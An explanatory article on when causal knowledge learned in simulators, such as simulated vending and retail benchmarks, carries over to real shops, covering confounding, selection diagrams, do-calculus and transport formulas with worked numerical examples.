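# When causal knowledge learned in simulations and on online platforms holds in the real world

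## What it means to learn causes in one environment and act in another

Causal knowledge is knowledge of what an action does, such as how a drug affects a fever or how a price cut affects sales. People and AI systems often gain it in one setting and use it in another. Doctors prescribe drugs based on trials in other hospitals, engineers train robots in simulators, and AI companies train and test agents (AI systems that choose and carry out actions on their own) in imitation offices, shops and websites. The source environment is the setting where the knowledge is learned, and the target environment is the setting where someone intends to use it. Statisticians, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied when a causal claim from a source holds in a target, mostly under the names "external validity" and "transportability".

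Suppose an agent runs a simulated shop that buys a snack for $1 and sells it for $2. The shop sells 100 a week, for a profit of $100. When the agent tries a 10% discount, weekly sales rise to 130 and profit rises to $104, and repeated tests give the same result. In the simulator, discounts raise sales, and this one also raises profit. Should the owner of a real shop cut the price of the same snack?

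*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests language models (programs trained on large amounts of text, like those behind chatbots) as agents running a simulated vending machine. The simulation has no customers and calculates sales with a formula. For each product, another language model, GPT-4o, supplies a normal price, the sales at that price, and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. The simulator uses the elasticity to adjust sales for the difference between the agent's price and the normal one. It then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds some random noise. One agent worked out that it sold more at weekends. This was true in the simulation because Backlund and Petersson had put weekday effects in the code, but it doesn't show whether a real vending machine would sell more at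 weekends.

### Watching prices and setting them

The agent has a big advantage over an analyst who studies a real shop's old records, because it sets the price itself. Managers choose prices for reasons that can also affect sales, which makes the effect of the price hard to isolate. Say a real shop sells 200 snacks in a busy week and 100 in a quiet one, half the weeks are busy, and a discount adds 10 sales in either. The manager offers the discount in 80% of busy weeks but only 20% of quiet ones. Average sales then come to 190 in discount weeks and 120 in the others. An analyst who compares the two averages will credit the discount with 70 extra sales, seven times its real effect. Busyness is a confounder, a common cause of the action and its outcome. If the manager flipped a coin each week instead, busy weeks would tend to split evenly between discount and full-price weeks, and the averages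 would be about 160 and 150.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use a notation that keeps watching and setting apart. They treat a system as a collection of mechanisms, each of which determines one variable from its direct causes and from chance. With Z for how busy the week is, X for the price and Y for sales, the shop has three:

- Z = f(U), how busy the week turns out to be
- X = g(Z, V), the manager's pricing habit
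- Y = h(X, Z, W), how customers buy

U, V and W stand for everything the model leaves out. A causal graph represents the same model with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects: Z to X, Z to Y, and X to Y. An intervention that sets the price to x, written do(x), replaces the manager's equation with X = x and leaves the other two equations unchanged. P(y | x) is the distribution of sales in weeks when the price happens to be x, and P(y | do(x)) is the distribution when someone sets the price to x regardless of the week. Comparing P(y | x) at the two prices gives the analyst's 70, while comparing P(y | do(x)) gives 10. Interventional knowledge is knowledge of P(y | do(x)).

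All of this assumes, as Pearl and Bareinboim state, that each mechanism is "invariant unless explicitly intervened on". Within a single shop, this means customers react to a $1.80 price in the same way whether it was set by a manager or by a coin flip. Any of the three equations may change in a different shop, and Pearl and Bareinboim use selection diagrams to mark which ones.

The gap between the two quantities can be large in real shops. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, studied a grocery chain in the American Midwest that randomized prices at 82 stores for 35 weeks, while 34 other stores carried on as usual. The experiment produced 389,890 random prices on 409 products. They estimated an elasticity of about -2.0 from the prices that managers chose, meaning that a 10% cut would go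 with roughly 20% more sales. They estimated -0.34 from the random prices, or about 3% more sales. The test stores had also shown an elasticity of about -2 before the experiment, and none of the standard statistical corrections closed the gap. For the $2 snack, an elasticity of -0.34 would turn the discount's $4 gain into a loss of about $17 a week.

Confounding may not explain the whole gap. In The Unjournal's *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, a set of public reviews that uses the paper's later, softer title, Lars Roemheld points out that with an elasticity of -0.34 the chain could raise prices by 20%, lose about 7% of its sales and take in about 12% more revenue. That is hard to reconcile with grocers' thin margins. He also notes that 93% of the ordinary price changes were temporary promotions, which shoppers may notice more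 than an unannounced change on the shelf. A second, anonymous reviewer suspects that the experiment measured elasticity at different price levels, but Bray, Stamatopoulos and Sanders (2024) report in the retitled version that the gap remains when the results are broken down by price level.

An older experiment makes the low figure easier to believe. Iyer (2026) recounts in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* that when the supermarket chain Dominick's moved regular prices by 10% in the early 1990s, volume moved by only about 3%, although researchers who later reconstructed those experiments could not replicate all of the published price changes. So part of the gap probably arises because a week-long promotion and a lasting change in the shelf price are different actions, even if a shop records both as "price".

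### Why a clean experiment is not enough

In a simulator, the agent can set any price in any week. If it sets prices at random, busyness is no longer related to price, so it is no longer a confounder. The experiment then has what Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, call internal validity, meaning that the treatment did make a difference in this particular experiment. External validity concerns which other populations, settings and versions of the treatment the effect extends to, and Campbell and Stanley thought no experiment could settle that question completely.

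More data from the source environment does not show whether a causal effect holds in the target environment. A million simulated weeks would pin down the price elasticity written into the simulator's code to several decimal places, but would not show whether real customers respond the same way. Experiments on real customers have the same limit. In *Do We Exploit all Information for Counterfactual Analysis?* (2020), a retailer changed the prices of five products by 5% to 20% in one group of municipalities and held them fixed in another. The resulting elasticities and best prices differed considerably between municipalities, so a sound experiment in one would have given the wrong price for another.

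Free experimentation can also fail within the simulation itself, which matters because language models now often play the customers. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini act as a shopper for 40 grocery products at eleven prices, from zero to twice the normal price. They also asked it to fill in details that the prompt left open. When the current price was higher, the model filled in higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for the competing product. Randomizing the price therefore did not prevent confounding, because changing the price also changed details that the prompt had not specified. Simulated demand first rose with price and then fell, while demand from about 1,000 human respondents fell as price rose. Telling the models how the experiment worked improved the results for every model that Gui and Toubia tested.

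### Where the mechanisms come from

Whether the simulated discount tells the real owner anything depends largely on the origin of the third equation, the one for how customers buy.

In a simulator, someone wrote the equation that determines how an action changes the outcome, or trained a model to stand in for it. *Vending-Bench* uses a language model's guess about how sales respond to price. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RetailBench*, built a simulated supermarket and fitted its price response to the historical Dominick's records. Managers chose most of the prices in those records, so the fitted response may also reflect their habits. Zhang and colleagues describe the simulator as a stress test for agents and warn against using it to forecast a real store's finances.

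A simulation's realism in one respect is poor evidence of its realism in another. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a network of 20 vending machines based on six months of sales records from a real company. In a test on eight weeks of later data, simulated total sales came within 0.7% of the real total. But the test replayed the machines' stock at standard prices, and Shi and colleagues chose the price elasticities (2.4 to 3.5 in absolute value) themselves. They call the price response "unvalidated by design". An agent that learned to discount in *AutoVend* would have learned from this price response, the part of demand that most needed checking.

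Simulators trained on past data can also reproduce the confounding in that data. Iyer studied a world model, a neural network that learns from past data to predict what will happen under a given plan, using invented store data with known true effects. When the merchants in the data promoted at random, one run of the model estimated the extra sales from their plans at 1.14 times the true figure. When they promoted in weeks of high demand, the estimate rose to between 1.33 and 1.40 times the true figure. An agent could therefore run flawless random experiments inside such a model and still get the wrong effect.

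The rules of a game are exact, but they may not match anything outside it. If a shop-management game doubles the sales of any item with a red tag, a player can learn that rule perfectly without learning how red tags affect sales anywhere else.

Customers on an online platform are real, unlike those in a simulation, but the platform's software decides which products each person sees and in what order, and the products compete for the same buyers. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) uses figures from Airbnb to show that a standard test, with new prices on some listings and old prices on the rest, can lead the experimenter to change prices in the wrong direction.

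### What can carry over

The agent could learn four things in the simulated shop: the size of an effect ("a 10% discount adds 30% to sales"); a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions from what it observes ("discount before busy weekends"); a model of the mechanisms; and skill at experimenting. Each can carry over to a new environment when another does not.

A model can recommend the right action even when it misjudges the size of the effect. Iyer's world model overstated the extra sales from promotions by a third or more, yet it picked the right weeks to promote. A merchant could have used it to time promotions, but ordering stock to match its predicted extra sales would have led to an error of almost half the true amount. Predictions of human behaviour show a similar pattern. Gui and Toubia cite an earlier study of 70 American experiments in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated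 at 0.85 with the real ones but were systematically too large, so they might be good enough for ranking options but bad for budgeting.

Conversely, a discount's effect on sales can carry over exactly from the simulator, yet the discount can still reduce profit. Suppose customers in the real shop respond just as they did in the simulator, but the snack costs the owner $1.20 instead of $1. The discount still raises sales from 100 to 130, but profit now falls from $80 to $78.

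An agent with a model of the mechanisms could have predicted this. If its model captures how price, busyness and cost each affect the result, it can substitute the real shop's cost and recalculate. But such a model has to be right about more things, and one part can be wrong while the others are right. In Iyer's data, temporary cuts had an elasticity of -2.5 and lasting changes to the regular price only -0.5. The world model applied much of what it had learned from temporary cuts to lasting changes, and the response it gave for a lasting change was 4.7 to 6.5 times too strong.

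Skill at experimenting depends least on the source's particular numbers. An agent that can vary prices at random in a new shop for a few weeks and read the results correctly doesn't need the simulator's elasticity. There is little direct evidence that agents learn this skill in simulated shops. Zhang and colleagues score how well agents gather evidence separately from how much money they make. In their simulator, GPT-5.5 looked up every required kind of record before 97% of its orders and price changes, but its prices were on average 18% away from the most profitable ones in the sales history, compared with 2% for a hand-written policy with access to hidden information. Looking up records is also much easier than designing a test. *AutoVend* comes closer to testing skill at experimenting, because its agents must infer demand from the results of their own decisions. Four of the five language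 models that Shi and colleagues tested did worse than a simple inventory rule, and the agents had trouble using feedback to improve their policies. Both studies measured performance only inside the simulator, so they don't show how the same agents would do in a real shop.

A sandbox is an environment for training or testing an AI system that limits what the system can affect outside it. Developers build sandboxes to watch an agent make mistakes or misbehave without harming real customers, and to give it experience that they want it to use in real work. A single sandbox can serve both purposes. Backlund and Petersson designed *Vending-Bench* partly to test whether models can acquire capital, an ability that plays a role in many scenarios of dangerous AI, and they acknowledge that developers who optimize their systems for a high score may strengthen that ability.

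## Selection diagrams and transport formulas

A discount that works in the simulated shop will also work in a real one if the two shops don't differ in any way that matters. In practice they will differ somewhere, so the owner needs to know which differences matter and whether anyone can correct for them. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Elias Bareinboim, then his doctoral student, developed a mathematical theory of this problem for a learner who can experiment in the source (here, the simulated shop) but can only observe the target (the real one). *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) gives the example of a robot that trains in a simulator and must then use its causal knowledge where experiments are costly or impossible.

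Earlier work on external validity mostly listed "threats", or ways a result might fail to carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim wanted assumptions that would guarantee that a result carries over. They suspect that researchers had avoided stating such assumptions because "threats are safer to cite than assumptions". Researchers look careful when they warn of threats, but they invite attack if they state an assumption explicitly.

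### Marking where two environments may differ

The theory starts from two structural causal models, M for the source and M* for the target. Each is a set of equations like the earlier ones for the snack shop. The two models share one causal graph, so each variable has the same direct causes in both. They may differ in their equations and in the distributions of the outside factors that the equations leave unexplained.

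A selection diagram adds selection nodes, or S-nodes, to the graph that the source and target share. The analyst draws an arrow from an S-node into a variable V whenever the equation that determines V, or the outside factors that affect V, might differ between source and target.

In one version of the snack shop, Z is the type of customer, X is whether the customer gets a discount, and Y is whether the customer buys. Arrows run from Z to both X and Y, and from X to Y. If the real shop may attract a different mix of customers, an S-node points at Z. If real customers may respond to prices differently from simulated customers of the same type, an S-node points at Y.

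An S-node takes one value in the source and another, written s*, in the target. A star also marks probabilities in the target, so the effect the owner cares about is P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*).

When the analyst leaves out an S-node at a variable, they assume that its mechanism is the same in the source and the target. With no S-node at Y, for example, they assume that a simulated bargain hunter and a real one respond to a discount in the same way. Total sales may still differ, because the mix of customers may differ. Adding an S-node is always the cautious choice, since it only admits a possible difference. But if every variable has an S-node, the analyst can't use anything learned in the source and has to work out the effect from observations of the target alone. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) uses these diagrams for an agent that chooses actions in a target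 environment, and also treats a missing S-node as meaning that the mechanism is identical in every environment.

S-nodes can also represent an effect that exists in only one environment. In the shop-management game where a red tag doubles sales, an arrow runs from the tag to sales. If red tags do nothing in reality, an S-node at sales can represent the absence of that effect in the target. The basic theory doesn't cover cases where the cause in one environment is the effect in the other.

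An S-node that points only at X does not prevent an experimental result from transferring. The simulated manager and the real one may give discounts for different reasons, but an experiment assigns discounts regardless of those reasons, so they don't affect what it measures.

### Three rules for rewriting a causal question

Pearl and Bareinboim call the effect P*(y | do(x)) transportable if its value is the same in every model that fits the selection diagram, the source's observational and experimental data, and the target's observational data. If two such models give different values, no analysis of these data can determine which is correct. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses this definition, extended to several sources.

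To test for transportability, the analyst writes the effect as P(y | do(x), s*) and rewrites it step by step until S appears only in terms that contain no do. A term without S is the same in both environments, so experiments in the source can supply it. A term with S but no do describes what happens in the target when nobody intervenes, so observations there can supply it. A term with both would need an experiment in the target, which the learner can't run.

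The rewriting uses the do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in 1995. Its rules depend on whether a set of variables blocks every path between two others, where a path is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. On the path discount ← customer type → purchase, customer type creates an association between discounts and purchases, and comparing only customers of the same type blocks the path. But a variable that two arrows on a path point into blocks that path until the analyst takes the variable, or one of its effects, into account. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but someone who learns that at least one landed tails and then sees that the first landed heads knows that the second landed tails.

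In each rule, W stands for any other variables the analyst takes into account. The rule applies when X and W together block every path between Z and Y after certain arrows are removed from the graph.

- Rule 1 drops an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w). The analyst first deletes the arrows into X. If the price and the customer's type already settle the chance of a purchase, the customer's shoe size adds nothing.
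- Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w). The analyst deletes the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z, which leaves only the paths that could confound Z with Y. If a coin flip decides who gets a discount, watching discounts is as good as setting them.
- Rule 3 drops an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w). The analyst deletes the arrows into X and into Z, except for any part of Z that affects W. Repainting the stockroom doesn't change what customers buy, so a forecast of purchases can ignore it.

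Pearl (2012) points out in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* that analysts with purely observational data use the rules of do-calculus to remove every do-operator from an expression, whereas for transport they only have to separate the do-operators from S.

### From Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the theory with a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York. The trial measures the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y at every level of a third variable Z. The right way to apply the results in New York depends on what Z is.

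**Age.** Suppose Z is age, New Yorkers are older on average, and nothing else relevant differs. The only S-node that matters points at Z, and the derivation goes as follows:

- P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*), by definition
- = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*), splitting the population by age
- = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*), by rule 1, because treatment and age together block every path from S to the outcome
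- = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | s*), by rule 3, because treatment doesn't change anyone's age
- = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The last line is a transport formula. It weights the effect at each age in the Los Angeles trial by the share of New Yorkers of that age, which a census can provide. Demographers have reweighted figures like this for over a century, and the theory adds an account of when it works.

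*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) applies the formula to a trial in two Indian cities, Vadodara and Mumbai. Banerjee and colleagues gave schools there an extra teacher for pupils who had fallen behind. Mathematics scores rose by similar amounts in both cities, but language scores rose less in Mumbai, where families were richer and children already read better. If income were the only difference between the cities, researchers could predict the effect in Mumbai by reweighting Vadodara's results to match Mumbai's incomes, without running a trial there.

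A single hidden common cause of income and scores is enough to make this fail. Suppose parents' schooling raises both family income and children's scores, but nobody recorded it. If wages are higher in Mumbai, parents there will tend to have less schooling than parents with the same income in Vadodara, so the effects at each income no longer match. In the diagram, arrows from the S-node and from schooling meet at income, so adjusting for income opens a path from the S-node through schooling to scores. Hünermund and Bareinboim note that the effect is then not transportable in general.

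Suppose the trial recorded language skill but nobody recorded age. Skill has no effect on the treatment or the outcome, but it is correlated with age, which affects both. More people have good language skills in New York than in Los Angeles. If this is only because New Yorkers acquire the skills younger, and the two cities have the same age distribution, the effect carries over without adjustment: P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)). The effect does not carry over unadjusted if New Yorkers have more skill because they are older.

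Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let the treatment raise recovery by 10 percentage points among younger people and 30 among older people. Half of Los Angeles is older, and 80% of its older people but only 40% of its younger people have good language skills. The trial would then find an average gain of 20 points, made up of 23.3 points among the 60% of people with good skills and 15 among the rest. In New York, 70% have good skills. The same figures lead to three different correct answers:

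| What Z is, and why New York differs | True gain in New York |
|---|---|
| Z affects recovery directly, as age would, and more New Yorkers have the higher level | 20.8 points |
| Z is language skill, and New Yorkers acquire it younger | 20 points |
| Z is language skill, and 75% of New Yorkers are older | 25 points |

Reweighting by Z is right only in the top row. In the bottom row, the researchers can't calculate the true figure, because they never measured age. More data of the same kind wouldn't help them tell the rows apart, because the graph for age can reproduce any joint distribution of X, Y and Z that the graph for language skill can produce, as Pearl and Bareinboim show.

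**A biomarker.** In the remaining case Z lies between the treatment and the outcome. A drug lowers cholesterol, say, and lower cholesterol reduces heart disease, though the drug may also act on the heart in other ways. New Yorkers' cholesterol responds differently to the drug, so the S-node points at Z. The derivation starts as it did for age, but rule 3 no longer applies to the term P(z | do(x), s*), because the drug does change cholesterol. If no hidden factor affects both who takes the drug and their cholesterol, rule 2 applies instead and turns the term into P*(z | x):

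P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The weights now come from New Yorkers who already take the drug and those who don't. Suppose 20% of untreated people in both cities have low cholesterol, as do 80% of treated people in Los Angeles and 40% in New York. Among treated people, heart disease affects 10% of those with low cholesterol and 30% of those with high cholesterol. Among untreated people, the rates are 15% and 35%. The drug then cuts heart disease from 31% to 14% in Los Angeles, but only to 22% in New York.

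This formula still holds if a hidden factor affects both taking the drug and getting heart disease, but not if one affects both taking the drug and cholesterol. In that case, researchers could run a small trial in New York that measures only cholesterol, which is much quicker than waiting for heart disease to develop.

Hünermund and Bareinboim observe that online advertising has the same structure. A campaign's effect depends on how often people see the advertisement, which depends on how they use the platform. A company that tested its campaign on desktop users would need to know how often mobile users see the advertisement before it could predict the campaign's effect on them.

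### The shop in numbers

In the snack shop example, customer type can play the same role as age. Suppose the simulator contains equal numbers of two types of customer, bargain hunters and regulars. The agent randomizes discounts and records purchases for each type. In the real shop, only one in ten customers is a bargain hunter, but each type responds to discounts the same way as in the simulator.

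| | Buy at full price | Buy with discount | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain hunters | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Regulars | 25% | 30% | 5 points |
| Simulated shop, half bargain hunters | 22.5% | 45% | 22.5 points |
| Real shop, one-tenth bargain hunters | 24.5% | 33% | 8.5 points |

The transport formula gives the real gain as 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 points. If a discount has to raise purchases by more than 10 points to pay for itself, it earns money in the simulator and loses money in the real shop. The agent's experiments were correct, and the only other number it needs is the share of bargain hunters among real customers. A rough estimate is enough, because the discount is profitable whenever that share is above one in seven.

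An owner who checked the simulator against full-price sales would see little sign of trouble, because it predicts that 22.5% of customers buy at full price and 24.5% really do. A larger difference between the simulated and real shops appears only when customers are offered a discount.

The calculation also depends on how bargain hunters are identified. The simulator's code assigns every customer a type, but a real owner has to guess it from visible behavior, such as coupon use. Coupon use may be a proxy for bargain hunting, as language skill is for age. If the real shop merely promotes its coupons more heavily, more customers will use them without being keener on discounts, and reweighting by coupon use will give the wrong answer.

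### When no formula exists

The purchase mechanism itself can also differ, in which case an S-node points at Y. Ignoring the two types, suppose the real shop gives discounts to members of its loyalty club, who make up half of its customers, and charges everyone else full price. The agent sees only the price each customer got and whether the customer bought. In these records, 40% of customers with a discount buy, compared with 20% of those without one.

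At least two models of the real shop fit:

- In model A, every customer has a 20% chance of buying at full price and a 40% chance with a discount. A discount raises any customer's chance of buying by 20 points.
- In model B, members have a 40% chance of buying at either price, and everyone else has a 20% chance at either price. Discounts do nothing.

Both models produce the same records, because members never pay full price and nobody else gets a discount. Both are also compatible with any experimental result from the simulator, because the S-node at Y allows the real purchase equation to differ from the simulated one in any way. Yet the discount clears the 10-point threshold under model A and is a waste of money under model B, so the effect is not transportable.

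Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove the general point with a similar pair of models. All their variables are 0 or 1, a hidden fair coin U sets X, and S is 0 in the source and 1 in the target. In one model, Y = X ⊕ U ⊕ S, where ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". In the other, Y is 1 if S is 1 or if X ⊕ U is 1. With S at 0, the two equations are identical, so the models agree on every observation and experiment in the source. In the target, X always equals U when nobody intervenes, and both models then make Y equal to 1 every time. If someone sets X to 1 in the target, however, Y equals 1 half the time in one model and always in the other. (The last line of the published proof swaps these two values, but its truth table has them this way round.)

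The smallest diagram in which the effect of X on Y cannot be transported has an arrow from X to Y, a hidden common cause of both, and an S-node at Y. In larger diagrams, the effect can be impossible to transport even without an S-node at the outcome. For example, if discounts affect purchases only by changing how long people browse, the effect cannot be transported when discounts and browsing have a hidden common cause and there is an S-node at browsing.

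An S-node at the outcome is much less serious when nothing hidden links the action to the outcome. Suppose the real manager had flipped a coin to decide who got a discount. The gap in the records, 40% against 20%, would then be the real effect, because P*(y | do(x)) = P*(y | x). The owner could ignore the simulator and estimate the effect from the shop's own records, even if the real purchase mechanism differed from the simulated one in every respect. Pearl and Bareinboim call this case trivially transportable.

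Records can sometimes be enough even when a hidden common cause exists. Bareinboim (2014), in *Generalizability in Causal Inference*, works through the old suggestion that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Assume that smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and that the gene doesn't affect tar except through smoking. Researchers can then measure how smoking changes tar, measure how tar changes cancer among people with the same smoking habits, and combine the two:

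P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′)

Here z is the amount of tar, and x′ runs over the possible smoking habits. The result requires both assumptions but no experiment. Ordinary shop records seldom have this structure, and the usual corrections failed on the records of the grocery chain that Bray and colleagues studied.

*Transportability of Causal Effects* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) proves that an effect is transportable if and only if the do-calculus can reduce it to the required form. If no sequence of steps works, then no transport formula exists. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds the formula when there is one. The algorithm breaks the effect into pieces and tries to take each piece either from the source's experiments or from the target's observations. When it fails, it returns the part of the diagram that causes the failure. A later paper by Bareinboim and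 Pearl, *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, extends this completeness result to several sources with only some experiments available in each.

The formulas also show what to measure. In one diagram with seven variables and two S-nodes, Pearl and Bareinboim find that two of the variables need not be measured and that the learner needs only two distributions from the target. An agent about to enter a new environment could use such a result to decide what to measure first, but it would need a separate result for each decision. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) points out that the theory handles one query at a time, so a formula may exist for the effect of discounts on purchases but not for their effect on customer loyalty.

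The conclusion that no formula exists also depends on allowing the equations to take any form. Stronger assumptions about the equations can make an effect transportable. If the owner knows that the real shop's better location adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a purchase at every price, and changes nothing else about how customers buy, then the gain from a discount is the same as in the simulator for each type of customer, despite the S-node at Y. Where no such assumption is believable, the data may still put upper and lower bounds on the effect.

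### Knowledge that the source cannot supply

All these results take the selection diagram as given. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that placing the S-nodes requires more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for a single environment, and that their method is immediately useful only to someone who knows, at least roughly, where the two environments may differ.

Comparing records from the two environments does not reliably show which mechanisms differ. Suppose the simulator works like model A, the real shop works like model B, and both normally give discounts to club members. Their records will match perfectly, yet a discount raises a customer's chance of buying by 20 points in the simulator and not at all in the shop. *AutoVend* could mislead an owner in this way, because its total sales closely matched the real company's but its price response went unchecked. When records differ, the difference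 often can't be traced to one mechanism. Lower sales in the real shop could come from a different mix of customers or from customers who respond differently to prices.

Observations of the target can still expose some mistakes. If the two types of customer behave identically in both shops, then 20% of real bargain hunters and 25% of real regulars should buy at full price. If 35% of real regulars do, and nothing hidden links prices to purchases, the analyst was wrong to leave out the S-node at Y. If the figures match, the assumption has passed only a weak test, because nobody has yet seen a real customer respond to a discount.

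For many simulators, an accurate selection diagram would have an S-node at the outcome, where it most limits transport. *Vending-Bench* relies on GPT-4o's guesses about how sales respond to price, so a diagram for applying an agent's pricing experience to a real business would need an S-node at sales. The agent's price experiments would then contribute nothing to an estimate of the real effect, unless a stronger assumption about how those guesses relate to real customers could be defended.

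Longer practice can't fix this, because the S-nodes keep the same setting throughout the simulator. Evidence about which mechanisms the real shop shares with the simulator has to come from someone who knows the real customers, or from trying the discount on some of them.

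## Theory for differences that are only partly known

When no transport formula exists for a simulator and a real shop, the owner may be able to get what the simulator lacks from another source, or may be able to use the data to narrow the effect to a range that is good enough for a decision. An agent that can try things in the real shop can also use its simulated experience to choose what to try first.

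### Combining several sources

Suppose discounts affect purchases only by making customers browse for longer, so the causal graph is discount → browsing → purchase. In the real shop, hidden factors link discounts to both browsing and purchases, so an agent can't work out the effect of discounts on purchases from the shop's records alone. The agent has practised in two simulators. Simulator A models browsing correctly, but its designer guessed how browsing leads to purchases. Simulator B models purchases correctly but browsing wrongly. The diagram for A therefore has an S-node at purchases, and the diagram for B has one at browsing.

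Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, show that neither source is enough in a case like this, but that the two together are. With X for the discount, Z for browsing time and Y for a purchase, the derivation goes as follows:

- P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)), splitting customers by browsing time
- = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), do(z)) P*(z | do(x)), by rule 2, because no hidden factor links browsing to purchases once someone sets the discount
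- = Σ_z P*(y | do(z)) P*(z | do(x)), by rule 3, because discounts affect purchases only through browsing
- = Σ_z P^B(y | do(z)) P^A(z | do(x)), taking each factor from the simulator that shares its mechanism

Some invented numbers show what the agent gains:

| | Long browsers, full price | Long browsers, discount | Short browsers who buy | Long browsers who buy | Gain from discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
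| Simulator A | 30% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 6 points |
| Simulator B | 30% | 45% | 10% | 50% | 6 points |
| Real shop | 30% | 60% | 10% | 50% | 12 points |

If a discount has to add more than 10 points to pay for itself, an agent that relied on either simulator alone would reject a profitable discount. Averaging the two results wouldn't help, since both are 6 points. The agent has to take browsing from simulator A and purchases from simulator B.

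Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that finds such a combination whenever one exists, for any number of sources. In one of their diagrams, with six variables, the formula needs data from both sources and observations of the target. Extra sources help only if they differ from the target in different places. If the effect can't be derived from one simulator, adding a second with the same selection diagram won't help. Ten simulated shops whose customers are all based on a language model's guesses would each have an S-node at purchases, so experiments in all ten would help the owner no more than experiments in one.

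### Working with a range

In the earlier example, the real shop had only bargain hunters and regulars, and a discount raised purchases by 8.5 points overall. Now suppose a tenth of the real customers are tourists, a type the simulator never contained, and the other nine-tenths have the same mix as before. The owner knows nothing about tourists, so a discount might put all of them off (−100 points) or win all of them over (+100 points). The overall effect therefore lies between 0.9 × 8.5 − 10 = −2.35 points and 0.9 × 8.5 + 10 = 17.65 points. The 10-point threshold falls inside this range, so the owner still can't tell whether the effect reaches it.

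The owner can still use the range to decide what to find out. The discount pays if it raises tourists' purchases by more than 23.5 points, so a rough trial on tourists alone could settle whether to offer it. Knowing that 20% of tourists buy at full price would not be enough, because the effect on them could still be anywhere from −20 to +80 points, and the overall effect anywhere from 5.65 to 15.65. If tourists made up less than about 1.6% of customers, the owner could reject the discount without learning anything about them.

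*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* uses the term "partially transportable" when the diagram and the data confine the probability of an outcome under an action to a range narrower than 0 to 1. The simplest such range needs only records:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

No transport formula exists for the loyalty-club shop, but its records still limit how large the effect of a discount can be. Half of its customers got a discount, and 40% of those bought, which is 20% of all customers. The other half got no discount, and anywhere from none to all of them might have bought with one, so between 20% and 70% of all customers would buy if everyone got a discount. By the same reasoning, between 10% and 60% would buy if everyone paid full price. The discount could therefore change the share who buy by anywhere from −40 to +60 percentage points. With two possible actions,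 a range of this kind is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so records alone can never show that a discount helps if the hidden confounding could be of any strength.

Source data can narrow the range. The paper's method breaks an effect into pieces, as the transport algorithms do, and uses the exact value of every piece that transports. If a source shares a piece's mechanism with the target but hidden causes make its exact value impossible to compute, the method uses a range like the one above. It can't bound the effect if every source has an S-node at the same piece. The paper doesn't guarantee that its ranges are as narrow as the data allow, so the data may settle a decision that the computed range leaves open.

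### Searching for an adjustment set without a graph

These methods all start from a selection diagram, which the owner may be unable to draw. *Transportability without Graphs* (Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou, 2026) replaces the diagram with a statistical search. The search needs a randomized experiment in the source and ordinary records from the target, with the same action, outcome and background variables in both. For the shop, the target records would show whether real customers bought and whether they had a discount.

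The search looks for an adjustment set. This is a group of background variables Z such that comparing only customers who are alike on Z removes two problems at once: the confounding in the target's records, and any difference between the environments that matters for the outcome. For a set like this, the experiment and the records must agree:

P(y | do(x), z) = P*(y | x, z)

Lelova and colleagues reason backward from this equation, inferring that Z is a valid adjustment set if the two sides agree. For each candidate set, their program measures how well the target's records predict the experimental results, compares this with how well a model that ignores the records predicts them, and turns the comparison into a probability that the set is valid. It begins with no variables and adds or drops one at a time. It searches only within the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables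 that carries all the available information about the outcome, because if any valid set exists, one exists there. If the best set has a probability of 50% or less, the program returns no estimate. Lelova and colleagues prove that, for variables with a limited number of values, the probability tends to 1 for valid sets and to 0 for all others as both datasets grow.

They tested the method on a marketing experiment that sent emails to some of about 64,000 customers. They kept a fifth of the data as the experiment and altered the rest to produce biased records for which no set of variables was valid. When the extra bias affected 29% of customers, the method rejected the full set of variables in all 20 runs, even with only 50 customers in the experiment. When it affected 15%, the method rejected the set in 5 of 20 runs with 50 customers and 10 of 20 with 1,000. A rival test designed to find bias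 in small groups, at its strictest setting, rejected the set in 9 of 20 runs with 50 customers and all 20 with 1,000. So the method could easily overlook a small group that responds differently, such as the tourists.

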